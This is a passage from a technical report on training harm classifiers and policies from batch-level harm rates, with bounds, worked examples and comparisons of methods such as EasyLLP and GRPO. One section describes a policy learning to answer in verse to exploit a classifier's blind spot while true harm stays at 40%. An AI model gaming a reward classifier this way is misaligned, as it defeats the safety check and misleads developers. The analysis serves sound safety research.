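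Saket's algorithm takes the better of two classifiers. One matches every pair with a rate of 0% or 100% but may match none of the mixed pairs. The other matches, on average, at least half of the mixed pairs and a quarter of the rest. The better one always matches at least two-fifths of the reports. A much better guarantee is unlikely. Saket (2022) proved in *Algorithms and Hardness for Learning Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions* that matching more than about four-ninths is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method that always succeeded would also solve a huge class of problems with no known fast method. For batches of up to three, he gives a fast method that matches at least one-twelfth of the reports. For batches of q outputs, matching more than about 1/q is NP-hard, even with a combination of several linear classifiers.

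The true pattern of harm can be very simple in these hard cases. Suppose an output is harmful exactly when it contains at least one word from a secret list. A list that matches all the labels is easy to find when each output is labeled individually, but *Hardness of Learning Boolean Functions from Label Proportions* (Guruswami and Saket, 2024) proves that with batches of two, finding a list that matches even 1% of the reports is NP-hard, although a list that matches all of them exists.

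These discouraging results concern the worst possible data. *PAC Learning Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions* (Brahmbhatt, 2023) showed that efficient learning is possible under assumptions about how the data are distributed. A developer also doesn't need to match every report exactly, and the corrected label avoids this requirement by averaging over random batches.

### What a developer would need

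A developer needs stored outputs to recover individual labels, because asking the policy the same question again may produce a different answer. The developer must also choose the batches, or at least know exactly what was in them. Neither Google's Recorder system nor the sealed audit of Gemini allows this.

The reports must also be precise. With 1,000 harmful outputs among a million, a random batch of 500,000 contains about 500 of them, give or take 16. If the reviewer rounds the harm rate to a hundredth of a percentage point, nearly nine in ten reports will be 0.10%, and the rounding will remove most of the information.

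Overlapping batches reduce the number of reports but not the work of reviewing, because a reviewer has to judge every output in a batch, while a scale can weigh a whole group of coins at once. Reviewing 17,300 batches of 500,000 outputs from scratch would take more than eight billion judgements. Judging each output once and storing the label takes only a million, and also keeps the labels consistent across batches.

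A developer with this much freedom could ask about batches of one. A minimum batch size wouldn't keep individual labels hidden, because the developer could request a count for 1,001 outputs and another for the same batch without one of them. The difference between the two counts is the missing output's label, so overlapping reports are a privacy risk, and repeated queries can reveal the labels in a hidden test.

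Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues point out that a single report is enough to identify every harmful output if a batch may contain multiple copies of the same output. Suppose a batch contains one copy of output 1, two of output 2, four of output 3 and eight of output 4. A harm count of 10 can only be 2 + 8, so outputs 2 and 4 are harmful. The batch roughly doubles in size with each extra output, but ten outputs need only 1,023 entries.

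## Theory: how much more data a harm classifier needs

A developer who can't put the same output into many batches has to learn from averages over different outputs. With random batches, the corrected label k(α − p) + p is right on average, and its noise determines how much data a harm classifier needs.

### Noise from the rest of the batch

For an output with hidden label z, the corrected label equals

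z + (number of harmful outputs among the other k − 1) − (k − 1)p

The developer wants z. The other two terms average zero and act as noise. The outputs in a random batch are independent, so their variances add. For outputs with probability of harm η, the variance of the corrected label is

(k − 1)p(1 − p) + η(1 − η)

An individual label has the second term too. The first is the cost of batching.

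Suppose one kind of answer is harmful half the time, and a developer wants to estimate that figure with a standard error of 10 percentage points. An individual label has a variance of 0.25, so this takes 0.25/0.1² = 25 labels. With batches of 100 that each contain one such answer, the number of batches depends on the base rate:

| Base rate | Variance of the corrected label | Batches needed |
|---|---|---|
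| 1% | 1.23 | 123 |
| 10% | 9.16 | 916 |
| 30% | 21.04 | 2,104 |
| 50% | 25.00 | 2,500 |

Batching requires less extra data when harm is rare, because outputs that are almost always harmless add little noise. At a base rate of 1%, the other 99 outputs in a batch contain no harmful ones 37% of the time, and the number of harmful ones typically differs from its average by about one. At 30%, they contain about 30 harmful outputs, give or take 4.5, so one more or one fewer is hard to detect. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove a bound with the same factor p(1 − p) for EasyLLP, their 2023 method of training on corrected labels. The extra noise disappears when p is 0 or 1, because every label can then be inferred from the rate.

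The saving is largest for kinds of output that are much more harmful than average. Dividing the two variances shows how many batches replace one individual label of a given kind:

1 + (k − 1)p(1 − p) / η(1 − η)

With batches of 100 and a base rate of 1%, this is about 5 for answers that are harmful half the time and 35 for answers that are harmful 3% of the time. For answers that are harmful at exactly the base rate, it always equals the batch size, k.

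Showing that a kind of answer is safe is even harder. Suppose one kind is never harmful, and the developer wants to be 95% sure that its harm rate is below 1%. With individual labels, about 300 harmless ones are enough. With the same batches of 100, the developer needs about 26,500 reports, because the other outputs still add noise to the count even though these answers never add to it.

Rare kinds of output also take a long time to appear, whatever the overall harm rate. If the answers that are harmful half the time make up one output in 10,000, only about 1% of batches of 100 contain one. The developer needs about 12,300 batches, or 1.23 million outputs, to collect the 123 that do. Larger batches contain such answers more often, but their harm rates are noisier. With 10,000 outputs per batch, the developer still needs about 10,000 batches, or 100 million outputs. With individual labels,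 the developer could search the log for 25 of these answers and have a reviewer judge only those.

### How the guarantees improved

A harm classifier has to learn about every kind of output at once, including kinds the developer hasn't thought to separate. Theorists measure its success by its *excess error*, which is its average loss minus that of the best candidate classifier. Let β be the largest excess error the developer will accept, and let n be the total number of outputs in all batches.

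With individual labels, n grows like 1/β² in general, but only like 1/β if one candidate gives every output its true probability of harm. A candidate close to the true one then has nearly the same loss on every output, so the noise in comparing the two shrinks along with the gap between them. In both cases n also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles the data needed.

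When harm is rare, β has to be small. Under square loss, which is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the label, a classifier that gives every output the base rate has an excess error of at most p(1 − p). At a base rate of 1%, that is 0.0099, so a classifier that has learnt nothing about individual outputs would meet a target of 0.01. The table therefore uses β = 0.001, with batches of 100. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the proportions are meaningful:

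| Guarantee | Outputs in general | Outputs in the favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels | 1/β² = 1 million | 1/β = 1,000 |
| EasyLLP (2023) | k²/β² = 10 billion | none in the original paper |
| Li and colleagues (2024) | – | k³/β = 1 billion |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2025) | k/β² = 100 million | k/β = 100,000 |

The EasyLLP paper describes a k-fold increase in error for ordinary gradient training. Error falls with the square root of the amount of data, so offsetting this increase takes k² times as many outputs. The error would have been larger with the paper's first idea, which was to give each output a random label of 0 or 1, using the reported rate as the probability of a 1, and then apply the correction. At a base rate of 1% and k = 100, the corrected label has a variance of 99, compared with about 1 when the correction is applied to the rate itself.

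For rich models, the k² factor may overstate how much more data is needed. Li and colleagues restate the EasyLLP bound for yes-or-no classifiers as the sum of two terms, one growing like kd/β² and the other like k²/β², where d measures how many different patterns the candidate classifiers can represent. If d is far above k, as it would be for a large neural network and batches of 100, the first term dominates and the classifier needs close to k times as much data.

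Li and colleagues' own bound applies to a stricter favourable case, in which some candidate classifier labels every output correctly. That excludes the dose answers that are harmful 40% of the time, since no yes-or-no label is right for all of them. Li and colleagues call the k³ loose, and another theorem in the same paper supports this by showing that k log k/β outputs are enough if the developer picks the classifier that reproduces the most reported counts.

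Counting matches is fragile, however. Suppose every output has a 55% chance of harm, and the only candidates are "all harmful" and "all safe". Neither matches the count of a mixed batch, so the developer learns nothing until a batch of 100 is entirely harmful or entirely safe, which would take about 10²⁶ batches. The average harm rate would show which candidate is better after a few reports.

The 2025 method of Busa-Fekete and colleagues needs no perfect labels. Write h(x) for the classifier's predicted probability of harm and h̄ for its average over all outputs. For each batch, the loss is

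[k(α − p) − Σ(h(x) − h̄)]² / k + (h̄ − p)²

where the sum runs over the outputs in the batch. The square bracket compares the batch's surplus of harms with the surplus that the classifier predicts from the texts. The last term checks the overall rate. Like the debiased loss of Li and colleagues, the whole expression equals the square loss on single outputs on average.

With this loss, harms elsewhere in the batch add noise only if the classifier fails to predict them. For a reasonable classifier, the bracket is typically of order √k, so its square divided by k does not grow with the batch. Busa-Fekete and colleagues checked this in a simulation with a known pattern of harm. The variances of the two earlier methods rose in proportion to k, while their own estimate's variance stayed near 0.034 as batches grew. Their estimate's variance did reach 0.055 at k = 256, because they estimated h̄ from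 a pool of 1,024 outputs and a larger batch left fewer outputs outside it.

The bound also covers cases between the two columns of the table. If γ is the average squared gap between the best candidate's probabilities and the true ones, n is of order k(γ + β)/β². With k = 100 and β = 0.001, this gives 100,000 outputs when γ is 0, 200,000 when it is 0.001 and 1.1 million when it is 0.01. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit without a perfect candidate.

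### Why a factor of k remains

Busa-Fekete and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the factor of k in every case. Their example has two equally common types of output, A and B, and two candidate classifiers, one of which is right. One predicts that A is harmful 55% of the time and B 45%, and the other predicts the reverse. The average squared difference between their predictions is 0.1² = 0.01, which is β here.

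The base rate is 50% either way, so the total number of harms can't settle the matter. The learner has to use batches that happen to contain more of one type than the other:

| Batch size | Typical surplus of one type | Gap between the predicted counts | Chance variation in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 50 |

The gap is always a fifth of the chance variation, so a report on 10,000 outputs is about as informative as a single label. In the proof, each report provides about 0.007 bits of information about which classifier is right, and a learner needs about 0.7 bits to be right 95% of the time. The learner therefore needs at least 100 reports, which means 10,000 outputs in batches of 100 or a million in batches of 10,000. The general proof requires k to be at least of order 1/β.

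Batching does not increase the number of outputs needed when the candidate classifiers predict different overall harm rates. If one predicts a base rate of 2% and the other 4%, the overall rate is enough to choose between them. This takes on the order of 1/0.02² = 2,500 outputs, whether they are labeled individually or reported in 25 batches of 100. Batching does increase the number needed to learn which outputs are harmful.

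The example is also a worst case because its base rate is 50%. Suppose again that answers of one kind make up one output in 100 and are harmful half the time. A developer who labels outputs at random would need 2,500 labels to get 25 of that kind. At a base rate of 1%, 123 batches are as informative as those 2,500 labels, so each batch is worth about 20 random labels, compared with exactly one at a base rate of 50%.

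A report can also be worth more than a label when the text determines whether an output is harmful. If either every A is harmful and every B safe, or the reverse, a single batch with unequal numbers of the two is enough to tell which. For noise-free labels and a fixed target error, Li and colleagues describe a family of classifiers that takes at least about d/log k batches to learn. That bound allows a batch to be worth up to about log k labels. It is not known how much a batch can be worth as the target error approaches zero.

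### Centring the rate and the batch

The 2025 bounds apply only to square loss. Developers often train classifiers with *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average loss. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2026) extends the k/β² bound to log loss and many other loss functions.

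With two possible labels, every loss has the form f₁ + zf₂. Here f₁ is the loss if the output is harmless, and f₂ is the extra loss if it is harmful. Write F₁ and F₂ for the averages of f₁ and f₂ over a batch. EasyLLP's estimate of the average loss is then

F₁ + pF₂ + k(α − p)F₂

The deviation α − p shrinks like 1/√k as batches grow, so k(α − p) grows like √k and the variance of the estimate grows like k. F₂ barely changes from one large batch to the next, so the last term is mostly a constant multiplied by noise. Applebaum and colleagues replace it with

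k(α − p)(F₂ − E[f₂])

where E[f₂] is the average over all outputs. They also replace F₁ and F₂ in the first two terms with their overall averages. The part they remove from the last term averages zero, so the estimate stays right on average. F₂ − E[f₂] also shrinks like 1/√k, and the two small factors together cancel the k. The variance is at most 2.5 times the variance of f₂ across single outputs, whatever the batch size.

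In the earlier example, dose answers make up a tenth of all outputs. Centring subtracts the average from each batch's counts of harms and dose answers. In batches of 100, the product of the two centred counts averages 3.51. Dividing this by ten, the expected number of dose answers per batch, gives 35.1%. Adding the base rate of 4.9% gives 40%, the true chance of harm from a dose answer.

With 10,000 batches, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points, and batches of 10,000 outputs give almost the same precision. If the developer instead averages the corrected labels of the dose answers, using the exact base rate, the standard error is 2.4 points with batches of 100 and about 22 points with batches of 10,000. Estimating the base rate from the same 10,000 batches would remove this difference, because the deviations α − p would then sum to zero. But training usually updates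 a classifier on a few batches at a time, and the deviations don't cancel within so small a group.

A developer with m batches therefore has about as good a guarantee as one with m individual labels. Leaving out constants, 10,000 random batches of 100 outputs are equivalent to 10,000 individual labels under this guarantee, 100 under the k²/β² bound for EasyLLP, and one under the k³/β bound. Labeling every output individually would give a million labels, so even the best guarantee is only as good as having 1% of them.

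If the batches differ in size, the average size replaces k. The guarantee depends on the number of reports. Even if a company's weekly batches were random, a year of weekly harm rates would give a developer only as strong a guarantee as about 52 labels, whether each report covered a thousand outputs or a million.

To handle losses without an upper limit, Applebaum and colleagues divide the batches into groups, average the loss within each group and take the median of the averages, so that a few extreme batches can't determine the result. They compare the candidates in pairs using this median and discard the losers. This is impractical for neural networks, so they instead use gradient training with the centred loss in their experiments. They also prove the faster k/β bound for some losses. For log loss, the bound requires predictions to stay away from 0 and 1. That is awkward when harm is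 rare, because a good classifier should then give most outputs a probability near 0.

### When reports are scarcer than features

The bounds leave out constants, but for linear regression there is an exact formula. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, study a model that predicts a number from d features of each item and sees only the average number for each batch. They assume features that follow a bell curve and random batches. Fitting the batch averages gives predictions whose error has a variance of

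σ² / (n/(kd) − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in a single item's number. Since n/k is the number of batches, this is the same error as with one individually labelled item per batch.

With 1,000 features and a million individually labelled items, the variance is σ²/999. Grouping the same items into batches of 100 raises it to σ²/9, which is 111 times as large as with individual labels, and batches of 500 raise it to σ², which is 999 times as large. The variance grows faster than the batch size k as the number of batches falls towards the number of features. At k = 1,000 there are as many batches as features, and the error is unbounded.

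Another method is to give every item in a batch the batch average as its label and train as usual. The predictions are then very stable but almost flat. With batches of 100, they vary only about a hundredth as much as they should. Javanmard and colleagues find that this method can still be the better choice if the noise is large enough. In the example with a million items, σ² would have to be about nine times the variance of the true signal. They also combine the two methods using a weight the developer can tune, and the best mixture can do better than either one alone.

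### When the base rate moves

These data requirements assume that batches are random and don't overlap. Ma and colleagues find that methods built on this assumption do worse when outputs are grouped into batches by content. For their own method, they bound how far the loss on the observed batches can be from its expected value, and the bound grows with the square root of the batch size. But that loss measures how well the classifier matches the moments of batch counts, so the bound doesn't give the number of outputs needed to reach a given error on single outputs.

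The developer must also know or estimate the base rate, and estimating it is easy while it stays constant. With 10,000 batches of 100 and a base rate of 1%, the estimate is typically off by a hundredth of a percentage point, which shifts every corrected label by about one percentage point. Several of the proofs use a separate group of batches for this estimate. Li and colleagues show that doing so preserves their bound for EasyLLP, and conjecture that the separate group isn't necessary.

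A changing base rate causes larger errors. Suppose the rate is 1% in the first half of a year and 2% in the second, and the developer uses the average of 1.5% throughout. With batches of 100, corrected labels are about 50 percentage points too low in the first half and 50 points too high in the second. These errors cancel for answers that are equally common in both halves. But if harmless holiday recipes are three times as common in the second half, their corrected labels average about 25%, so a classifier would learn to treat them as dangerous.

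Centring protects against a wrong base rate only if the average of f₂ is right. In Applebaum and colleagues' analysis, the factor k multiplies the product of the errors in the base rate and in the average of f₂. If the developer assumes a rate of 1% when it has always been 1.2%, the corrected labels are 20 points too high, but the centred loss hardly changes. In the holiday example, the mix of outputs and the harm rate change together, so both averages are wrong and the recipes still appear to be 25% harmful.

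A developer can reduce this error by estimating both averages separately for each period. Applebaum and colleagues re-estimated the base rate in every chunk of 65,536 records when training a model to predict clicks on a stream of online advertisements. At a harm rate of 1%, a chunk of that size would give the base rate to within about 0.04 percentage points. With batches of 100, that would mean an error of about four percentage points in each corrected label. Shorter periods follow a changing rate more closely but make each estimate less precise.

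Re-estimating the base rate doesn't help if the same text becomes more or less likely to count as harmful, for example because reviewers adopt a stricter policy. The harm rates of old batches then reflect an outdated standard, so the developer has to discard those batches or give them less weight. Busa-Fekete and colleagues leave drifting data to future work, though they expect low-variance estimates to have an advantage there because such estimates can adapt faster.

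## Theory: training a policy directly on batch harm rates

A developer who only wants a less harmful policy can skip the harm classifier and train the policy directly on the reported rates. Every output in a batch then gets the same reward, so a harmless answer gets a low reward if its batch contains several harmful ones. The policy still moves in the right direction on average, and nobody has to identify which outputs were harmful.

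### The shared-reward gradient

Training changes a policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, in many small steps. For an output y to a prompt x, write s for ∇ log π(y | x), the direction of change that raises the log of that output's probability fastest. The developer wants to know ∇p, the direction in which the base rate of harm rises fastest, and step the opposite way. A change in the parameters affects p only through the probabilities of the outputs, and each probability π changes at a rate of π times s. Therefore

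∇p = E[z s]

With individual labels, the developer can estimate this by multiplying each output's s by its label and averaging. With only a harm rate, the developer can use

g = (α − b)(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k)

where b is a *baseline*, a number chosen without looking at this batch, such as the average harm rate of earlier batches.

The average of g is exactly ∇p, which can be shown by writing α as the average of the k hidden labels and multiplying out. The product has k terms that pair an output's label with its own gradient, and k(k − 1) cross terms that pair one output's label with another output's gradient. The cross terms average to zero because the policy draws its outputs independently and s averages to zero over the policy's outputs, since probabilities must add up to one. The baseline term also averages to zero because s does. The remaining k terms each average ∇p/k, so together they average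 ∇p.

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* uses the same formula for set reinforcement learning, and notes that when a set's score is the mean of single rewards, the problem reduces exactly to ordinary reinforcement learning. A harm rate is a mean of individual labels, so training on it has the same objective as training on the labels themselves, but with a noisier signal.

The formula also works when harm comes from a combination of outputs rather than from any single one. For example, if dangerous instructions are split into two halves that are harmless on their own, the cross terms no longer vanish, and they capture the harm of the two halves together. Training then lowers the expected reported rate, even though no classifier that judges outputs one at a time could be correct.

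### A policy with two answers

Suppose a policy gives either a harmless answer A or a harmful answer B. It has one parameter θ, and the chance of B is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is one half when θ = 0. At that point s is 0.5 for B and −0.5 for A. With batches of two and a baseline of ½, there are three kinds of batch:

| Batch | Chance | α − b | s₁ + s₂ | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 25% | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
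| A and B | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and B | 25% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average of g is 0.25, which is the true slope of the harm rate. Lowering θ by that amount cuts the chance of B from 50% to about 44%. With individual labels, the estimate (z − b)s is 0.25 for both A and B, so the developer gets the exact slope from any single output. With batch rates, half the reports give an estimate of 0 and the other half give 0.5, twice the true slope.

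The baseline only reduces noise. With b = 0, a batch of two Bs would give 1 and every other batch would give 0. The average would still be 0.25, but the variance would be three times as large.

Most outputs in a larger batch are harmless. If the baseline harm rate is 2% and a batch of 100 has a rate of 3%, training makes all 100 outputs less likely, including the 97 harmless ones. A harmless output is as likely to be in a batch above the baseline as in one below it, so over many batches the increases and decreases in its likelihood cancel out. A harmful output always adds one percentage point to its batch's rate, so training gradually makes it less likely.

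The trained policy contains some information about which outputs are unsafe. A developer can compare the probabilities that the trained and original policies give to an output. A sharp fall relative to other answers to the same prompt suggests that training penalized the output as harmful, although noise in training can cause the same fall.

### What sharing the reward costs

Let V be the average squared length of s, and suppose that harm is nearly independent of s. This is a reasonable approximation for a language model with billions of parameters, because most of an output's gradient concerns wording that has nothing to do with harm. Take the baseline equal to p. With individual labels, the estimate is the average of k terms (z − p)s, so its variance is

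p(1 − p)V / k

With a shared reward, α − p has variance p(1 − p)/k and the sum of the k gradients has variance kV. Their product has variance

p(1 − p)V

which is k times as large. A report on 100 outputs is therefore about as useful for a training step as one labelled output. If a step normally uses 1,000 labelled outputs, matching its precision takes 1,000 reports, or 100,000 outputs in batches of 100. Making the batches larger does not help, because the extra outputs add as much noise as signal.

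A good baseline matters more in large batches. At a base rate of 1%, setting b to zero doubles the variance with batches of 100 and multiplies it by 11 with batches of 1,000.

The drawback is the same as for the corrected label, k(α − p) + p. Subtracting p from that label leaves k(α − p), so g is what a developer would get by running ordinary training with corrected labels in place of the true ones. But policy training is much less sensitive than classifier training to how the batches are formed. Grouping batches by user shifts the corrected labels enough to ruin a classifier, but a policy learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt, and the shift is the same for every answer. The gradient therefore stays correct on average as long as the grouping depends only on the prompts or the users, but not if it depends on the answers, for example if all refusals go into one batch.

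Grouping adds noise. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kapoor, Freed et al., 2024) analyses the similar case of a team whose members all train on the team's total reward. The variance of each member's gradient is the sum of one term per teammate and one term for every pair whose contributions are correlated. The paper describes this variance as growing roughly linearly with team size, which is right if the contributions are uncorrelated. If they are strongly correlated, the paper's bound grows with the square of team size.

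Harm labels in structured batches are correlated in this way. If half the batches of 100 come from users with a 5% harm rate and half from users with a 1% rate, a single baseline of 3% makes the variance of g about 2.4 times what it would be with random batches. Using a baseline of 5% for the first group and 1% for the second removes the extra variance.

### Local and global rewards

Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a team unavoidably needs more trials to learn from its average reward than from each agent's own reward. Their example has n agents, such as a city's traffic lights, that each choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0. The number of trials needed grows only like log n if the learner sees each agent's reward, but a learner that sees only the team's average needs at least about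 0.32n/ln(n + 1) trials to get within 5% of the best result. For 100,000 traffic lights, that is about 2,800 trials.

The proof uses a counting argument like the one behind the limits for overlapping batches. An average of n zeros and ones has only n + 1 possible values, so m trials can lead the learner to at most (n + 1)^m different policies. There are 2^n possible sets of right actions, so unless m is large, some of them are far from every policy the learner could reach.

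The outputs in a batch correspond to the agents, but they all come from one policy, whereas each traffic light has its own action to learn. A larger batch therefore adds no new unknowns, so the number of reports needed stays about the same as k grows, and the total number of outputs grows in proportion to k. The theorem would apply directly to a policy that had to memorise a separate answer to each of n unrelated prompts and received one harm rate for all of them.

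*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) gives upper bounds for gradient training that show the same gap. Its method removes from each agent's reward whatever that agent could not have influenced. For N agents that never affect one another, this lowers the bound on the number of samples from order N³ to order N². A developer with only batch rates cannot use this method, because it requires knowing the individual rewards.

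### Why comparing outputs within a batch fails

Many developers train language models with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which draws several responses to the same prompt, scores each one and subtracts the group's average from each score. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this is the ordinary policy gradient with the group average as its baseline, and that a group whose scores are all equal contributes nothing to the gradient.

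If the group is also the batch, all its responses get the same reward. For example, if eight responses have a batch harm rate of 25%, each gets a reward based on 25%. The average reward is the same, so every difference from it is zero and the policy never changes, no matter how many reports arrive. The baseline here is computed from the batch's own rate, which breaks the rule that b must not depend on the batch.

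This is an extreme case of a problem that Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. They prove that GRPO credits each response with its effect on its own reward minus its average effect on the rewards of the other responses in its group. When the whole group shares one reward, a response that lowers the harm rate raises every other response's reward as much as its own, so the two effects cancel. A baseline that doesn't depend on the response avoids the problem.

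*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) illustrates how much the baseline can matter. It trained a model on school mathematics problems with four answers per problem, each scored right or wrong. Subtracting the group average raised accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points, to 28.4%, because groups in which all four answers were right or all four were wrong provided no training signal. Giving each answer +1 or −1 regardless of the others raised accuracy to 73.8%. Using groups of eight recovered much of the lost signal, since fewer of them had equal rewards. Larger groups would not help with a shared harm rate, which makes the rewards equal in groups of any size.

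A developer can restore the signal by comparing answers across batches. They could draw eight answers to each of 100 prompts and put one answer to each prompt in each of eight batches. Each answer is then scored by its batch's harm rate, so the eight answers to a prompt can be compared. Subtracting the average of the other seven rates from each batch's rate gives an unbiased gradient. Subtracting the average of all eight, as GRPO does, only shrinks the gradient by an eighth. Because every batch covers the same prompts, differences in prompt risk also cancel out.

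*Poly-EPO* draws N responses, forms many smaller, overlapping sets from them, and credits each response with the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets. When the scores are harm rates and the sets are all six pairs of four responses, each response's credit is a quarter of the difference between its own label and the average label of the other three. The method recovers the individual labels because the harm rates of the six overlapping pairs are enough to determine them.

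Gao and colleagues' remedy, Team-GRPO, has the same side effect. It credits a response with the change in the group's average reward when that response is left out. A developer who knows the harm rate with and without an output can work out that output's label, and then doesn't need a special training method. If each output may appear in only one report, neither method can be used, and the developer can only compare separate batches.

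### Three routes to a lower harm rate

The shared-reward gradient is one of three ways to use batch rates. The developer can also fit a harm classifier and use its scores as rewards, or compare whole versions of the policy.

| Route | What the developer must see | Use of old batches | Worth of a report on k outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-reward gradient | outputs and rates | little | about one label |
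| Harm classifier as reward | outputs and rates | full | about one label, many times over |
| Comparing versions | rates only | only for versions already tried | k labels, but only for the overall rate |

The gradient is correct on average only for outputs of the current policy, so each training step needs fresh batches. A run of 500 steps with 1,000 reports each uses half a million reports. A developer can reuse old outputs by weighting them by how much more or less likely they have become, but for long texts these weights soon become extreme. If each of the 500 tokens in an answer becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes 145 times as likely.

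A classifier can learn from every reported batch, within the accuracy limits given earlier, and then score any number of new outputs without further reports. In Bagnell and Ng's simulations with hundreds of agents, the learner given only global rewards similarly estimated each agent's own reward from the totals by least squares, then chose the best actions. A gradient method on the global reward did significantly worse.

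The weakness of this route is that training rewards whatever the classifier scores as harmless. Suppose 40% of dose answers are harmful, whether in prose or in verse, but the classifier was trained on almost no verse and predicts a 1% chance of harm for it. At first only 1% of dose answers are in verse, so the mistake barely affects the classifier's average error. Training then pushes the policy towards verse. By the time 96% of dose answers are in verse, the classifier's predicted harm rate has fallen from about 40% to under 3%, but the true rate is still 40%.

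Even without such exploitation, the classifier becomes outdated as the policy changes, because its guarantees cover only outputs from the policy that produced its training batches. Harm rates from new batches reveal both problems. In the verse example, a single report on 100 dose answers would give a harm rate near 40% when the classifier predicts 3%. The developer could not tell from the report what had gone wrong, but could add the new batches to the training data and refit the classifier.

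A developer can also combine the two routes. Let f be the classifier's score for an output and f̄ its average over the batch. Then the estimate

(f₁s₁ + … + f_k s_k)/k + (α − f̄)(s₁ + … + s_k)

is right on average however bad the classifier is, provided it was fixed before the batch arrived. The first part trains on the classifier's scores, and the second corrects them using the gap between the reported rate and the predicted one. The better the classifier, the smaller the gap and the less noise it adds. In the earlier example where a tenth of all outputs are dose answers, a perfect classifier cuts the noise from sharing the reward by about 30%. The rest comes from answers whose harm the classifier can't predict. In exchange for that remaining noise, the developer gets a policy that cannot profit for long from the classifier's mistakes.

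When the developer can't see the texts, as in Google's Recorder system or a sealed audit, the only remaining option is to compare the harm rates of different model versions. Large batches don't hurt this comparison, because the developer wants to know the overall rate. But small improvements are hard to detect. Distinguishing a harm rate of 4% from one of 3.9% by two standard errors takes about 300,000 outputs from each version. Training usually proceeds by thousands of small improvements, and each comparison tests only one of the billions of directions in which a large model can change.

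The theory for learners who can't see their own actions is also discouraging. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) studies a learner that takes a series of actions in each episode but observes only the total reward, not the actions or the situations it met. The paper gives an efficient method and proves that its regret, the reward lost while learning, must grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

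A developer can avoid this exponential growth when outputs are independent, because their effects add up. Suppose the developer can switch each of 20 safety instructions on or off, and each instruction affects only its own kind of prompt. There are more than a million combinations, but 21 versions are enough to measure every instruction's effect: one with all of them off, and one for each instruction switched on alone. Switching on a different half of the instructions in each version works better, since every report then contains information about all 20. This method works for a short list of changes that the developer already suspects will help, but it does not replace training that adjusts every parameter at once.

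### When the learner chooses what to add up

Theorists usually measure this kind of learning by its *regret*, the total reward a learner loses compared with using the best policy from the start. If regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, and 100 times as many episodes make it ten times smaller.

Learners that see only the total reward of each episode can achieve this. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) proves it for problems where the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features. One of the paper's two methods is the first for this kind of feedback to use policy optimisation, the family of methods common in training language models. Both methods estimate the weights from the totals by least squares, so they resemble the classifier route. *Adapting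 to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) covers problems with a limited number of situations whose dynamics the learner knows. It reduces regret to logarithmic growth when rewards follow a fixed pattern, and keeps square-root growth when they change arbitrarily.

More surprisingly, splitting the total into smaller sums hardly helps. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* divides each episode of H steps into m equal segments and gives the learner the sum of the rewards in each. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret over K episodes grows as √(HK) for every m. In simulations with 100-step episodes, regret was nearly the same with one sum per episode as with 100.

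This is consistent with the k-fold penalty for batching because the learner in these problems chooses its actions and can repeat the same one for a whole segment. A sum of 100 rewards from the same action is as good as 100 separate rewards for estimating that action's value. A random batch mixes different outputs, so the learner has to rely on small chance differences in the mix between batches.

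This advantage carries over to AI outputs if the developer can decide what goes into each batch. One batch of 100 dose answers measures their 40% harm rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. If the batches of 100 are random and a tenth of the outputs are dose answers, the developer needs about 120 reports to reach the same precision by fitting a straight line to the reported rates. The developer still learns nothing about any particular answer. Someone also has to sort the outputs by kind first, so the method can't identify a harmful kind of output that nobody thought to batch separately.

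The result also depends on each report being the sum of a segment's rewards. In the other version of the problem, each segment gets only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the chance of a thumbs-up rises along an S-shaped curve with the segment's total reward. The regret then contains a factor of exp(Hr/2m), where r is the largest reward a single step can give, and the paper proves that an exponential factor of nearly this size is unavoidable. With H = 100 and r = 0.5, the factor is about 1.3 for 100 segments and 72 billion for one segment. In long segments, the total is often so high or so low that the answer is almost always the same. For example, total rewards of 9 and 10 get a thumbs-up 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, so telling them apart takes more than 100,000 reports on each.

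*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast between sum feedback and thumbs-up feedback when rewards depend on known features. In the thumbs-up version, the learner can also choose where each segment begins and ends, but equal segments still give the best guarantee.

An audit that reports only whether a batch contained any harm uses a different curve but loses information in a similar way. At a base rate of 1%, about one in 23,000 batches of 1,000 outputs is free of harm. Halving the base rate raises that to one in 150, so a developer would probably need well over a hundred reports to notice the improvement. The harm rate would show it almost at once, since the typical number of harmful outputs in a batch would fall from ten to five.

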